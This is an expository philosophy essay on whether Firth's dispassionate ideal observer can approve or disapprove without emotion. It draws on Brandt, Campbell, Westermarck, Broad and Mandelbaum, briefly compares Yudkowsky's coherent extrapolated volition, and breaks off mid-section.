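# Emotion in ideal observer theory and in extrapolated volition

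## The puzzle of a dispassionate judge who must react

Ideal observer theory is a view in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what could make them true. According to the theory, an act is right if an imagined ideal judge would approve of it, and wrong if that judge would disapprove. The judge knows the facts and has no stake in the case. Defenders of the theory think that the answers to moral questions depend on how such a judge would react, though they do not usually think that one exists.

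The idea goes back to the eighteenth century, when the Scottish philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith explained moral judgement through the feelings of a spectator who sets self-interest aside. Kawall (2006) notes in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* that it is controversial whether either held the theory in its modern sense, though both are clear precursors. The American philosopher Roderick Firth introduced the modern version in his 1952 article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". Richard Brandt and Thomas Carson later defended their own versions, and R. M. Hare gave a similar role to a being he called the archangel.

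The theory is attractive partly because it seems to let moral opinions be correct or mistaken, since people can be wrong about how the observer would react, without requiring belief in strange moral facts that are independent of all minds. Kawall quotes a list of merits that Brandt drew up for Firth's version in 1955. Two of them are that the theory explains why we value the advice of knowledgeable and impartial people, and why our feelings, especially our sympathies, come into play when we think about ethics. The second is odd praise for Firth's version, because Firth's observer is dispassionate.

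### Firth's schema and the six traits

Firth defined any ethical predicate P, such as "right" or "wrong", with a schema that Ben-Moshe quotes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*: "x is P" means that any ideal observer would react to x in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth called this reaction the "ethically significant reaction". He wanted the definition to be absolutist, meaning that a word like "right" should not change its meaning with the speaker the way "my" and "here" do, so the schema refers to any ideal observer rather than an idealised version of the speaker.

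To fill in the traits, Firth looked at how people rate one another as moral judges. We discount the opinion of somebody who has the facts wrong, or who stands to gain from the verdict. Pushed to the limit, such complaints yield a list of six traits:

- The observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts. Ethical facts stay off the list, because a definition of "right" that relied on a judge who already knew what was right would go in a circle.
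- The observer is omnipercipient, which means able to imagine every one of those facts vividly. In support, Firth mentioned a suggestion that some moralists had made, that we treat strangers worse than siblings largely because we picture their joys and sorrows less clearly.
- The observer is disinterested, with no interests that favour particular people or things as such. (The word does not mean uninterested.)
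- The observer is dispassionate, free of the emotions that make a judge partial. How much this excludes is in dispute.
- The observer is consistent, and reacts to the same act in the same way every time.
- In all other respects the observer is a normal human being.

Firth deliberately left kindness off his list of the ideal observer's traits. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes the passage in which Firth considers and rejects love and compassion. Firth thought these virtues do not in themselves make someone a better judge, even if they make them a better person. Whatever they contribute to judging, he thought, comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to accompany them, which are already on the list.

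The last trait, being otherwise normal, is hard to reconcile with the fourth, being dispassionate. A normal human being gets angry at cruelty and warms to generosity. If being dispassionate rules out all such reactions, it is hard to see what in normal human psychology would be left to produce approval.

### A reaction that makes the act right

How much this matters depends on what role the observer's reaction plays in the theory. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because the gods love it. Ideal observer theorists take the second option, with the observer in place of the gods. As Kawall puts it, actions are right precisely because of the favourable attitude an ideal observer would have towards them.

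Philosophers call theories of this kind response-dependent. In Campbell's general formulation, x has moral value if, only if, and because it draws a response R from a subject S. The words "and because" mean that the subject's reactions determine what the moral truth is. Many people who reject that claim could still agree that there might be a judge whose reactions always match the moral truth. The model for these theories is an old account of colour. John Locke thought that a tomato's redness was a power to produce a certain sensation in us, so nobody could explain what redness is without mentioning the sensation.

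Ben-Moshe distinguishes using an ideal observer's reactions as evidence of what is right from taking them to constitute what is right. Someone who thinks that moral facts hold independently of anyone's attitudes could use the observer in the first way, like a smoke alarm. An observer who never reacted would then be useless as evidence, but right and wrong would be unaffected, just as a fire burns whether or not the alarm works. Under ideal observer theory proper, the reactions constitute right and wrong. If the observer would react to nothing, then every statement of the form "x is right" is false, and so is every statement of the form "x is wrong". This puts the theorist close to the error theorist, who thinks that moral statements ascribe properties that nothing has.

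It also does not help to define a right act as one the observer does not disapprove of. An indifferent observer disapproves of nothing, so every act, including torture, would be right.

Campbell explains why the observer cannot skip the feelings and simply conclude that an act is wrong. If the relevant reaction is the belief that the act is wrong, then "wrong" means "such that an ideal observer would believe it wrong", and the definition is circular. If the observer instead infers the verdict from a principle, such as that all cruelty is wrong, then the principle settles the matter and the observer is unnecessary. Campbell concludes that the reaction has to be an attitude that does not aim at truth in the way belief does, and gives desires, hopes, fears and loves as examples. This is awkward for Firth, because a dispassionate and disinterested being would seem to lack most of these attitudes.

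### Four claims that do not fit together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) opens with a true story from the primatologist Frans de Waal. J., a handyman in a small French seaside town, spent a whole day putting in a skylight for a neighbour he barely knew. The work would normally have cost more than 600 euros, but J. didn't ask for payment. The neighbour's wife cooked lunch, and the couple ate it without offering J. any. A few days later the neighbour said how much fun it would be to take a diving course together, at about 150 euros each. J. saw a chance for the neighbour to return the favour and said he would love to go but had no money for it, and the neighbour went alone.

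Most readers will dislike the neighbour and think he behaved wrongly. Sentimentalists, who trace morality to our emotions and desires, hold that the dislike causes the moral judgment. Firth's observer knows how long the job took and what it was worth, and can imagine J.'s hunger as vividly as J. felt it. The puzzle is why this dispassionate judge would object to what the neighbour did.

The difficulty comes from four claims:

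1. An act is right only if the ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong only if the observer would disapprove.
2. Approval and disapproval are emotions, or at least require an emotion or an interest.
3. The ideal observer is dispassionate and disinterested.
4. A dispassionate and disinterested being has no emotions or interests.

The four claims cannot all be true if, as people ordinarily assume, some acts are right and others wrong. Claims 3 and 4 together imply that the observer has no emotions or interests. Claim 2 implies that such an observer approves and disapproves of nothing, and claim 1 implies that nothing is then right or wrong.

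Claim 1 is the theory itself and claim 3 comes from Firth's list, so most of the argument is about the other two.

Claim 2 has good historical support. Hume thought moral approval arises from the special pleasure we feel when we consider a person's character without reference to our own interests. Smith thought it is the pleasure of noticing that our sympathetic emotion matches the emotion of the person we are judging. In both accounts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on sentimentalism presents them, a spectator who felt nothing could not approve of anything. But Hume and Smith were describing human beings. Even if people approve by feeling, some other kind of mind might approve without it, and claim 2 requires that no mind could.

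The part of claim 2 about interests has defenders. Brandt, who had praised Firth's theory in 1955, wrote in 1979 that it was unclear whether a purely disinterested being would support a moral system at all. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young went further and argued that nobody has a motive to make moral judgements without a particular and passionate interest in how things turn out. Both remarks appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002). Young's claim is probably too strong as it stands, since people judge quarrels in distant countries and centuries in which they have no particular interest.

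Claim 4 depends on how one reads Firth. The same entry on impartiality gives him the most austere reading, on which the observer is incapable of any emotion, and remarks that such a being sounds deeply indifferent. Its worry is mainly that we would not trust the moral judgement of a person with no emotional responses. That worry is fair for a human adviser but slightly misses the problem for a response-dependent theory, in which the observer cannot be wrong because its reactions make acts right. The problem is that an observer without emotions may have no such reactions, which would leave nothing to make an act right.

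### The ways out

Someone could drop claim 1 and go back to treating the observer as an alarm, or accept that nothing is right or wrong. Either response gives up ideal observer theory as an account of morality. People who want to keep the theory have four other options, each of which changes one of the remaining claims.

They can reject claim 2 and deny that approval needs an emotion or an interest. The observer would then approve without feeling anything, perhaps by preferring one course of action to another. Campbell's argument limits this option, since the approval cannot just be a belief that the act is right.

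They can narrow claim 4 by keeping the word "dispassionate" but having it exclude fewer emotions. Jealousy and personal hatred are particular emotions, directed at a specific individual as that individual. Distress at cruelty to anyone is a general emotion, directed at a kind of thing regardless of who is involved. If Firth's trait rules out only particular emotions, the observer can be as upset about J.'s day on the roof as about the same treatment of anybody else.

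A milder change softens claim 3 by requiring only that the observer be calm. Brandt's own formula from 1959 describes someone fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial, "in a calm frame of mind" and otherwise normal. Such a person might feel what Hume called calm passions, which move a person with little felt disturbance but can still be strong. This proposal is compatible with the previous one, since a theorist could allow the observer general emotions and also require that they be calm.

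The last option is to replace "dispassionate" with a warmer trait. Jonathan Harrison objected to the requirement of dispassion soon after Firth's article appeared. According to Campbell, Harrison found Smith's spectator more plausible because sympathy stirs the passions in Smith's account. However, *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* (Rankin, 2010) attributes to Harrison a theory in which the being who reacts must be dispassionate, and argues for a passionate one on the ground that it gives people a motive to act. Campbell's observer is benevolent and cares impartially about the welfare of every conscious creature. Ben-Moshe returns to Smith and builds the impartial spectator out of the way actual people see themselves through one another's eyes, partly because Firth's observer seems too remote from human feeling for its verdicts to move anybody.

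All of these warmer observers would react to the skylight story, but their definitions risk circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality grants that a compassionate observer will not be indifferent. But the more good qualities a theorist adds to the definition, the closer it comes to defining the observer as whoever always judges well, which would not explain what judging well is.

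Another way of idealising judgement does not adopt claim 3 at all. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. What one person would want under those conditions is that person's extrapolated volition. The AI would act on the wishes on which people's extrapolated volitions agree, which Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Like Firth, he appeals to a hypothetical response under better conditions than ours. But he begins with the desires and emotions that people already have, including their love for their own children and their grudges, and then corrects them. So he does not need to explain how a being without feelings could come to care about anything. His difficulty is that he starts with the partial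 feelings that Firth excluded by definition, and it is an open question how many of them the corrections would remove.

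## What "dispassionate" and "disinterested" exclude

Firth gave "dispassionate" and "disinterested" technical meanings. His observer can have many emotions and interests, as long as none of them depends on who in particular somebody is. The fourth claim of the puzzle, that a dispassionate and disinterested being has no emotions or interests, is therefore false under his definitions.

### Firth's two definitions

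*Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu* (Jaśtal 2007) gives both definitions in Polish. The English versions below are translated back from that Polish and have not been checked against Firth's original text, so they should convey his meaning, but the exact words are not his.

Firth starts from properties. A property is essentially particular if nobody could define it without a proper name, or a word like "I" or "this" whose reference shifts with the speaker. Being a bridge is not such a property, but being the bridge my grandfather built is. A person then has a particular interest in something, x, if three things are true:

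1. The person desires x.
2. The person believes that x has some essentially particular property P.
3. The person would not desire x, or would desire it less, without the belief that x has P.

A disinterested observer has no particular interests.

Suppose a village is deciding where to dig a well, and a farmer wants it in the north field because he thinks the field is next to his house. If he stops wanting it there when he learns that the house next to the field is somebody else's, his interest was particular. An interest is not particular just because describing it involves a proper name. For example, a doctor who wants a clinic in Lagos because people there live too far from one would want it just as much in any other city with the same need.

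Firth treats emotions by analogy. The observer is dispassionate in that it is incapable of particular emotions, such as jealousy, self-love, personal hatred and others directed at particular individuals as such. Jaśtal does not give a separate test for emotions, but one can be formed by replacing "desires x" with "feels the emotion towards x" and changing nothing else.

Firth needs the second definition because he defines an interest as a kind of desire, and an emotion can distort a judgement without any desire about the outcome. For example, a retired teacher reads that a former pupil he could never stand has committed fraud. He has nothing to gain from the case and may not care how it ends, yet he judges the fraud more harshly than he would a stranger's. The two traits overlap a lot, since personal hatred usually brings a wish to see the person suffer, which disinterestedness already excludes.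 Together they are supposed to make the observer impartial.

Jaśtal explains why two definitions of impartiality fail, even though they may seem more natural than Firth's, which relies on proper names. Under the first, an impartial judge applies settled standards and keeps personal leanings out of it. The ideal observer has no settled standards to apply, because its reactions determine what the standards are. Under the second, an impartial judge ignores facts that are irrelevant to the case. But in ideal observer theory a fact is morally relevant only if it would affect the observer's reaction, so this definition would mean only that the observer is unaffected by whatever does not affect it. Firth's test avoids both problems because someone could apply it without knowing anything about right and wrong.

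### Jealousy, love, patriotism and anger

Jealousy is particular. Suppose a man is jealous of the colleague his wife laughs with at parties. If the woman laughing turned out to be her twin sister, his jealousy would go. No general description can replace "my wife", even one that fits only her. He may be the only left-handed dentist in town, but he is not upset because a left-handed dentist's wife is laughing with the colleague. If another left-handed dentist moved to town and his wife liked the same colleague, the first man would not mind.

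A mother's love for her own child is also excluded. Suppose two children need the last free bed on a ward equally urgently, and she hopes one of them gets it because that child is her daughter. She may care a great deal about the other child too. But Firth's third condition is met even if she would only desire this less, rather than not at all, if she didn't think the child was hers. Any extra feeling for her daughter therefore makes the feeling particular, and the ideal observer cannot have it.

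The observer need not disapprove of the mother. The principle that parents should care more for their own children names no particular person, so the observer can favour the practice wherever it occurs. Kawall credits the philosopher Cynthia Stark with the point that an impartial observer could approve of someone's favouring her loved ones. According to Campbell, it might do so because the world will tend to go better if parents develop partial cares for their own children. Firth's traits restrict what the observer feels but leave open what it approves of in other people, so it may be incapable of parental love and still favour it.

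Patriotism is usually particular, although patriots often give general reasons for it, such as their country's free press or its mountains. If another country had an equally free press and equally high mountains, someone who loved both countries equally would have a general admiration for countries of that kind, which the observer could share. Most patriots would not love both equally, because part of what they love is that the country is theirs.

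Harrison thought that excluding such feelings already meant taking a moral position. He asked why the observer should have to treat two cases alike when they differ only in which people they involve. That looks like a moral question, and under the theory only the observer's reactions can answer moral questions.

Firth has a fair answer to part of this. He took his traits from the way people rate moral judges, and most of us would stop listening to a judge who condemned Smith for taking a bribe but excused Jones, and could point to no other difference between the cases. Campbell goes further and holds that impartiality is part of what makes a point of view moral rather than self-interested, so including it only specifies that the point of view is a moral one. Neither answer will persuade someone who thinks loyalty to one's own family is the basis of morality. But that person loses less than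 it first seems, because the observer can approve of family loyalty in everyone.

Anger at cruelty to anyone is a general emotion in Firth's sense, even though it usually has a definite target, such as a man beating a dog outside a shop. Whether the anger is general or particular depends on the belief behind it. If an onlooker would be just as angry at anybody who beat any dog like that, the anger depends on a belief about what the man is doing, not about who he is.

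So Firth's observer can be angry at the neighbour in the skylight story, and it can want people in general not to take advantage of one another. Neither definition limits how strong the anger may be, since calmness is a separate matter.

Critics who find Firth's observer cold tend to take "dispassionate" in its everyday sense. Rankin's appeal to motivation, for instance, is a good objection to a being with no passions at all. To object to the observer Firth defined, Rankin would have to argue that only attachments to particular people can motivate anybody, which is much harder to believe.

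Omniscience may rule out more of the observer's emotions than dispassionateness does. Jaśtal reports Brandt's point that an omniscient being could never feel surprise, disappointment or anxiety. The observer could probably still feel anger at cruelty, since people stay angry about atrocities they have known about for years. But it would lack many feelings that Firth's two definitions allow.

### Prejudice that names nobody

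Suppose someone finds all old people disgusting and would like restaurants to keep them out. The disgust depends on the belief that a person is old, and being old can be defined without a proper name or the word "my". So the disgust is as general as anger at cruelty, and the test has the awkward result that a dispassionate observer could feel it.

Kawall quotes the philosopher Marilyn Friedman on biases that people often cannot see in themselves, such as covert racism and anti-Semitism, and hostility toward the aged or the disabled. Firth's test divides these biases into general and particular ones, and it would be bizarre to think that this difference matters morally. Hostility toward the aged or the disabled is general, and so is racism based on skin colour. Anti-Semitism is arguably particular, because it is hard to say what makes somebody Jewish without naming a particular people or religion.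 Hatred of the French is also particular, since nobody can define "French" without mentioning France.

Sadism is a starker example of the same problem. Delight in anyone's pain has the same form as distress at anyone's pain, and Firth can't use compassion to tell them apart because he left it off his list. Jaśtal makes the general point that even if we agree to ignore who people are, we can still ask which of their general features ought to matter.

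If anything removes general prejudice, then, it has to be one of the other traits.

Consistency helps least, because a person disgusted by old people is consistent if all of them disgust him, including himself once he is old. Dowling (1990), in *Universalizability, Needs, and Moral Judgements*, discusses a rule similar to Firth's requirement, that whoever makes a moral judgement about one case must accept it for all similar cases. Dowling finds that moral abominations can satisfy this rule, and so can pairs of contradictory judgements. Dowling also objects to a theory that relied heavily on the rule, because the theory would let the claim that one ought not to look at hedgehogs by moonlight count as a moral judgement.

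Omniscience does better against prejudice, because much prejudice rests on false beliefs, such as the belief that a skin condition is contagious or that people in wheelchairs cannot follow a conversation. The observer would have none of these. It would also know about its own biases, including those that Friedman thinks we need other people to point out.

Disgust does not always depend on what a person believes. Many people would refuse soup from a brand-new bedpan they know is clean. Someone whose disgust at old people comes from jokes he heard as a child does not get rid of it just by learning where it came from. To decide that he ought to discount the feeling, he would need a standard for which feelings to discount. Firth's observer does not start with one, because its omniscience covers only non-ethical facts.

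Omnipercipience is the most promising of the traits for excluding disgust. An observer who can vividly imagine what it is like for an old man when the waiter looks past him may find it hard to stay disgusted. Campbell thinks it plausible that imagining other people's lives makes most ordinary humans care about them. But he warns that it need not, since a vivid imagination might only help a vindictive observer understand how to harm people.

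Another difficulty is that the observer has to imagine everyone's experience, including the revulsion of the diner at the next table. Jaśtal worries that a being who entered equally into everyone's feelings might lose the ability to react for itself. Being shunned probably feels much worse than sitting near someone you find disgusting, but that difference counts only if the observer cares how people feel. The only trait on Firth's list that could make it care is that it is otherwise a normal human being.

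### What "otherwise normal" lets in

The other five traits describe what the observer knows and imagines, which biases it lacks, and how steadily it reacts. None of them includes liking or disliking anything, so the observer's likes and dislikes have to come from the normal human psychology that Firth adds at the end. But normal human beings are often prejudiced, so whatever makes the observer angry at cruelty may also make it recoil from old people.

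Richard Henson raised a related doubt in 1956. As Campbell quotes him, he saw no reason to suppose that Firth's observer would approve of people being happy rather than unhappy. The obvious answer is that normal people generally prefer others to be happy.

Campbell finds this unsatisfactory. If "normal" means human, then sadists and psychopaths can be ideal observers. If it means typical, then what counts as normal depends on who is alive, so a disaster that killed everyone except the sadists would make sadism normal. A theorist can block this by tying "normal" to what people are typically like now, in the actual world. But typical people might have been different. David Lewis, who held a similar theory about value, admitted that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, and that in one good sense it would then have been true for us to call them values. He found this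 disturbing but kept the theory, and Campbell accepts that the objection is not decisive.

Defining "normal" by what people are actually like makes the problem of general prejudice worse, if anything. Sadists are rare, but some disgust at signs of age or illness is common, so the standard would include it. According to Jaśtal, defenders of the theory seem to have in mind an average person considered apart from any particular culture or period. That might remove the prejudices people pick up from their surroundings, but it assumes that human nature has moral reactions of its own, apart from culture and period, which is far from obvious.

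Firth's schema offers a better defence. An act is wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove of it, so a prejudice that some normal people have and others lack cannot make anything wrong. If old people in restaurants disgust one observer and not another, it is not wrong for them to be there. But a single prejudiced observer can also prevent an act from being wrong. If the disgusted observer does not disapprove of turning old people away, the restaurant does nothing wrong by refusing to serve them.

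Firth did not expect ideal observers to disagree in this way. Jaśtal explains why with an example from the philosopher W. Galewicz. An observer with no fear of death or pain would hardly be human, but it is unclear how much of each fear it should have. Somebody judging whether a doctor should prolong a painful life will be swayed by whichever they fear more, and it seems that we could not choose the right levels of fear without making a moral decision. Firth's answer, as Jaśtal reconstructs it, is that nobody needs to choose them, because all people who were sufficiently well informed, imaginative and impartial would have the same fear of death and the same fear of pain. Presumably they would all feel the same about old people too.

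Brandt doubted this. He cited anthropological and psychological research that he thought suggested people from different cultures could share all the facts, have no personal stake, and still disagree. Firth replied that no such research could prove this, because nobody can rule out that the disagreements we see come from gaps in knowledge, self-interest or a failure to understand others. Jaśtal thinks neither side can win, since we can only guess at the observer's reactions by extrapolating from our own.

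That seems right, but a draw is not enough for Firth on prejudice. He needs prejudice to fade in any normal person who knew and imagined enough. That may well happen, and people do sometimes lose a prejudice after getting to know somebody. But this is a hope about human psychology, and his definitions don't guarantee it.

A theorist could instead define the observer as free from prejudice. Kawall suggests a virtuous observer. Campbell drops the requirement of normality and gives his benevolent observer as little other psychology as possible, so that stray attitudes, such as a wish that everyone would raise their left arm at 4.23 on a Tuesday, don't affect what has moral value. But the worry about circularity returns if theorists choose the observer's traits this way, which Harrison compared to rigging an election.

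### General concern without attachments

Dispassionateness may also exclude too much. Children usually learn to care about people by first caring about a few of them. A girl who hates to see her brother cry may later be upset when strangers cry. If concern for people in general grows out of love for particular people, a being incapable of that love might never develop concern for anyone.

An argument Campbell makes about imagination also helps here. Campbell likes beetroot chips. His friend loathes beetroot and may never have imagined enjoying it, but buys him the chips anyway because he cares about Campbell. Campbell concludes that a care can continue without whatever first produced it. In the same way, the girl may still care about strangers long after she and her brother have fallen out. The example is slightly awkward for Firth, since the friend cares about Campbell in particular. But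 Firth's observer does not need a childhood, because Firth can stipulate a being that has general emotions and no particular ones, and leave open how it came to be like that.

Attachments may also matter as a source of knowledge. Sivertsen, in *On the Practical Impossibility of Being Both Well-Informed and Impartial*, starts from Adam Smith's view that the ideal moral judge is both well-informed and impartial. In practice, our friends know us well but take our side, while strangers are impartial but know too little. Sivertsen considers whether people could overcome this problem by imagining themselves in another person's position, which might inform them without entangling them emotionally.

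People who try to judge as Firth's observer would face this problem, but the observer itself does not, because it is omniscient and omnipercipient by definition. Kawall, following Stark, argues that the theory does not require people to judge this way, since it is an account of what makes acts right and not a method for deciding what to do.

The word "normal" again raises a difficulty. Firth's observer is incapable of particular attachments, rather than just setting them aside to judge a case, and yet is otherwise a normal human being. A person who could not love or resent anyone in particular would be very strange, and it is hard to know what else about them would be different. Firth's definitions leave open whether they would still feel the ordinary goodwill that most people have towards strangers, or would know everything about J.'s day on the roof and not mind.

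## Whether approval and disapproval require emotion

The puzzle's second claim is that approval and disapproval are emotions, or at least require an emotion or an interest. Interests are no longer much of a problem for Firth, since his observer can have any interest that does not depend on who a particular person is. Emotions still need examining, because his schema does not specify the observer's reaction. If approval requires emotion, the observer must have an emotional make-up, and right and wrong depend partly on what that make-up is. If it does not, even an observer who never felt anything could serve as the ideal observer.

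### What the reaction cannot be

The ideal observer's reaction cannot be the belief that the act is wrong, because the definition would then be circular. The American philosopher William Alston tightened this constraint in *Moral Attitudes and Moral Judgments* (1968). He argues mainly against emotivists, who think that a moral judgement expresses an attitude and does not state a fact. But he also argues against a view very close to ideal observer theory, on which a moral judgement asserts that an impartial, reflective person with all the relevant facts would take a certain moral attitude.

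Alston asks what makes an attitude a moral one. Suppose Jones does not turn up for work. His colleagues can be annoyed without judging him morally, so annoyance is not enough. Indignation seems a better candidate, but a theorist who relies on it must explain how it differs from annoyance. Alston doubts that the difference is a special feel, since remorse, indignation and moral admiration feel nothing like one another. He thinks that emotions differ largely in the thoughts they involve. A disappointed person, unlike a grieving one, must think that something good they had expected did not happen. In the same way, an indignant colleague must be prepared to judge that Jones did wrong. Defining "wrong" through indignation is therefore indirectly circular, because explaining indignation requires the idea of judging something wrong.

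One way out that Alston considers is to define a moral attitude by the kind of fact that counts for or against it, such as facts about other people's interests. Emotivists would object, because they deny that there are objective limits on what counts as a reason for a moral judgement. Ideal observer theorists can accept such limits, since their theory is supposed to let moral opinions be correct or mistaken. But Alston suspects that any such restriction is itself a moral position, which someone who bases morality on the will of God would reject. The definition would also tie the observer's reactions to people's interests, and Firth wanted to avoid building in concern for others.

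The theorist therefore needs a reaction that we can identify without using moral concepts, and that a dispassionate being could have.

### Anger on someone else's behalf

Edward Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher and sociologist, thought that disapproval was a kind of resentment. *Ethical Relativity* (Westermarck, 1932) describes resentment as a hostile attitude towards a living being as a cause of pain, and approval as a friendly attitude, related to gratitude, towards a living being as a cause of pleasure. Westermarck thought nobody could ever have made a moral judgement unless somebody had already felt a moral emotion. In a particular case, a person may see that a murder is wrong and only then feel indignant, but he rejected the common view that it must happen in that order.

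For Westermarck, resentment is moral when it is disinterested and at least seems impartial. His test is to imagine changing one's own relationship to the people involved while leaving their relationship to each other the same. If a woman resents how the neighbour treated J. over the skylight, she can ask whether she would still resent it if the neighbour were her friend and she couldn't stand J.

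This offers a way around Alston's circle. A theorist can describe the observer's reaction as resentment and rely on the observer's other traits to make it impartial, without bringing in any moral belief. Westermarck finds resentment on behalf of others even in animals. He reports the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's observation that when a man punished one chimpanzee, a small, weak one would run up, try to hold his arm still and finally start hitting him. Alston would deny that the chimpanzee had a moral attitude, as he does for dogs and small children, because it cannot make moral judgements. The ideal observer theorist can agree, because the theory uses the reaction to determine which acts are wrong and so does not need it to be moral already.

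Firth's observer could have this emotion, since resentment towards anyone who behaves in a certain way is general. Firth requires more impartiality than Westermarck does. Westermarck counts an emotion as moral if the person who has it is not knowingly partial. A man who condemns killing inside his own tribe and praises the killing of outsiders can therefore have moral emotions, but Firth's observer could not react like that.

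But impartial resentment is too broad. Westermarck points out that people also feel hostile towards others who have harmed nobody but differ from them in taste, habit or opinion, and that dislike of anything new or foreign can turn into the idea that it is wrong. Firth's definitions fail to exclude these prejudices.

Westermarck thinks resentment is always a reaction to one's own pain, so an observer who resented the neighbour's behaviour would have to be pained by J.'s hunger. Imagining the hunger vividly might cause that pain, but Westermarck distinguishes being pained by the sight of suffering from taking a kindly interest in the sufferer. The man who walked past the wounded traveller may have felt as much pain as the good Samaritan did, and he got rid of it by walking past. Firth's description of what the observer knows and imagines doesn't settle which of the two men the observer would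 resemble.

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad worked out a related view in a 1945 paper, reprinted in the Aristotelian Society's *Methods in Ethics* (2015). Broad supposes that people have a "moral pro-emotion" towards some acts and a "moral anti-emotion" towards others. On the version he takes most seriously, to call an act right is to say, roughly, that any normal person in a normal state would feel the pro-emotion on contemplating it. Someone who is angry with the agent, jealous of him or frightened by him is not in a normal state. This view is close to ideal observer theory, with a normal person in place of an ideal one.

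Broad saw that his view looked circular. People seem to feel moral emotions because they think an act is right or wrong. If so, the view appears to imply that a man condemns a broken promise only as far as he believes most other people would condemn it, though he is hardly thinking about their reactions. Part of Broad's answer is that people can believe something without having its correct analysis in mind, just as someone can know that a tomato is red without having a theory of colour.

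His other answer comes from examining his own reactions. He asks a series of questions about an act, such as whether it would be deceitful, do more harm than good, or shift a burden of his onto someone else. Each answer tends to produce some feeling for or against the act. He then tries to allow for any oddities in his own emotions, and calls the act right or wrong according to the reaction that is left. His feelings are responses to ordinary features of the act, and they come before he judges it right or wrong.

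Firth's observer could react in the same way without circularity. Broad adds, though, that his parents, schoolmasters, friends and colleagues largely formed his own feelings about things like deceit. The observer had no such influences, so its feelings about deceit must come from its being an otherwise normal human being.

Like Lewis, who admitted that we might have valued seasickness, Broad has to address the possibility that our emotions might have been different. Just as people might have enjoyed castor oil and hated sugar, they might have felt the pro-emotion towards breaking promises. On this view, promise-breaking would then have tended to be right. Broad regards this as the most important objection that Richard Price, an eighteenth-century rationalist, made to theories of this kind.

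Broad replies that much depends on what "normal" means. The claim that pure water boils at 100 °C under normal pressure can be a discovery about water, or it can be part of what we mean by "pure water" or "100 °C". Similarly, if being normal includes being disposed to approve of promise-keeping, it is true by definition that normal people approve of it. Broad suggests that we confuse the two meanings and so come to think that a substantial truth about promises could not have been otherwise.

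The philosopher Robert Cowan is not convinced by this reply, and points out in *C.D. Broad on Moral Sense Theories in Ethics* (2015) that even if the sentence about normal people is ambiguous, the sentence "keeping promises tends to be right" need not be. The reply is even riskier for an ideal observer theorist, because if "normal" partly means "disposed to approve of keeping promises", the theorist has chosen the observer for the verdicts it gives.

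One passage in Broad's paper seems at first to refute claim 2. He imagines a being that can form general ideas, draw inferences and see necessary connections. It also has some intellectual feelings, such as curiosity and pleasure in a neat argument. Broad sees no logical impossibility in such a being knowing that one act is right and another wrong, while having no moral feelings about either and no wish to do one rather than the other.

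However, Broad gets this result by supposing that Price was right that certain responses are necessarily fitting in certain situations. A rational being could then in principle notice that telling the truth is fitting when someone asks a question, much as it could notice a fact about triangles. In ideal observer theory, there are no such moral facts to notice before the observer reacts. Broad's example shows at most that an unfeeling being could know moral facts if they already existed. It doesn't show that such a being could approve of anything, and Broad himself describes the being as one that doesn't.

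### A demand that the situation seems to make

Someone who sees a toddler wandering towards a busy road will probably feel that they have to do something. The American philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum based his account of moral experience on cases like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Phenomenology* (2021), he described a "reflexive felt demand", which people experience as directed at themselves and as coming from their circumstances, regardless of what they want.

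Firth was drawn to a similar idea. His schema does not specify the ideal observer's reaction, but he seems to have thought that it might be an experience of an act as called for or ruled out, rather than an emotion in the usual sense.

A felt demand would suit a dispassionate observer. When a picture hangs slightly crooked, many people feel that it needs straightening, but few would call this an emotion. The demand also does not seem to depend on one's own preferences, which fits an observer with no personal stake in anything.

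But the observer is in the wrong position to feel a demand of Mandelbaum's kind. The person by the road feels called on to act, whereas the observer is neither by the road nor J.'s neighbour, so it never has to act. Mandelbaum called judgements about other people, or about one's own past, "removed" judgements, and all of the observer's would be removed. He thought these too rest on a grasp of whether someone's response fits the situation. So the observer might sense that letting J. go without lunch does not fit the fact that he spent the day on the roof.

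If the observer detects a real misfit, the neighbour's conduct was wrong before any observer reacted to it, and the observer only detects the wrongness. Mandelbaum may have accepted this, since the encyclopedia takes his description of moral experience to favour moral realism. But it is incompatible with ideal observer theory, which holds that conduct is wrong because an ideal observer would disapprove of it.

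A defender of Firth could say that the observer has only an experience as of a demand, whether or not there is one. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, give this some support by arguing that nobody can tell by introspection whether such experiences purport to present a real moral property.

An argument in Mark Johnston's *The Authority of Affect* (2001) makes the defence harder. Johnston considers the theory that a scene's being ethereally beautiful is its being disposed to appear ethereally beautiful to us. If the appearance presents that very property, the theory is circular, because it defines the property as a disposition to present itself. Johnston does not mention Firth, but defining "required" as "such as to seem required to an ideal observer" would be circular in the same way.

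The way to avoid the circularity is to identify the experience by how it feels instead of by what it presents. A child can pick out the look of a ripe tomato without knowing what makes tomatoes red, and perhaps we can pick out the feeling of being called on in the same way. That makes the reaction much more like a feeling. The alternative is to treat it as intellectual, and Cowan notes that some rationalists think of moral intuitions as experiences that come from reason, unbidden but not emotional. But we normally identify an intellectual impression by what it is an impression of, which here would be the act's being wrong. So a theorist who tries to take the feeling out of the felt demand risks bringing the circularity back.

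### Judging without present feeling

People often condemn things without feeling anything at the time. A magistrate sentencing the fifth burglar of the day may be thinking mostly about something else and still disapprove of burglary. Alston says that one can make a moral judgement "in a cold dispassionate frame of mind".

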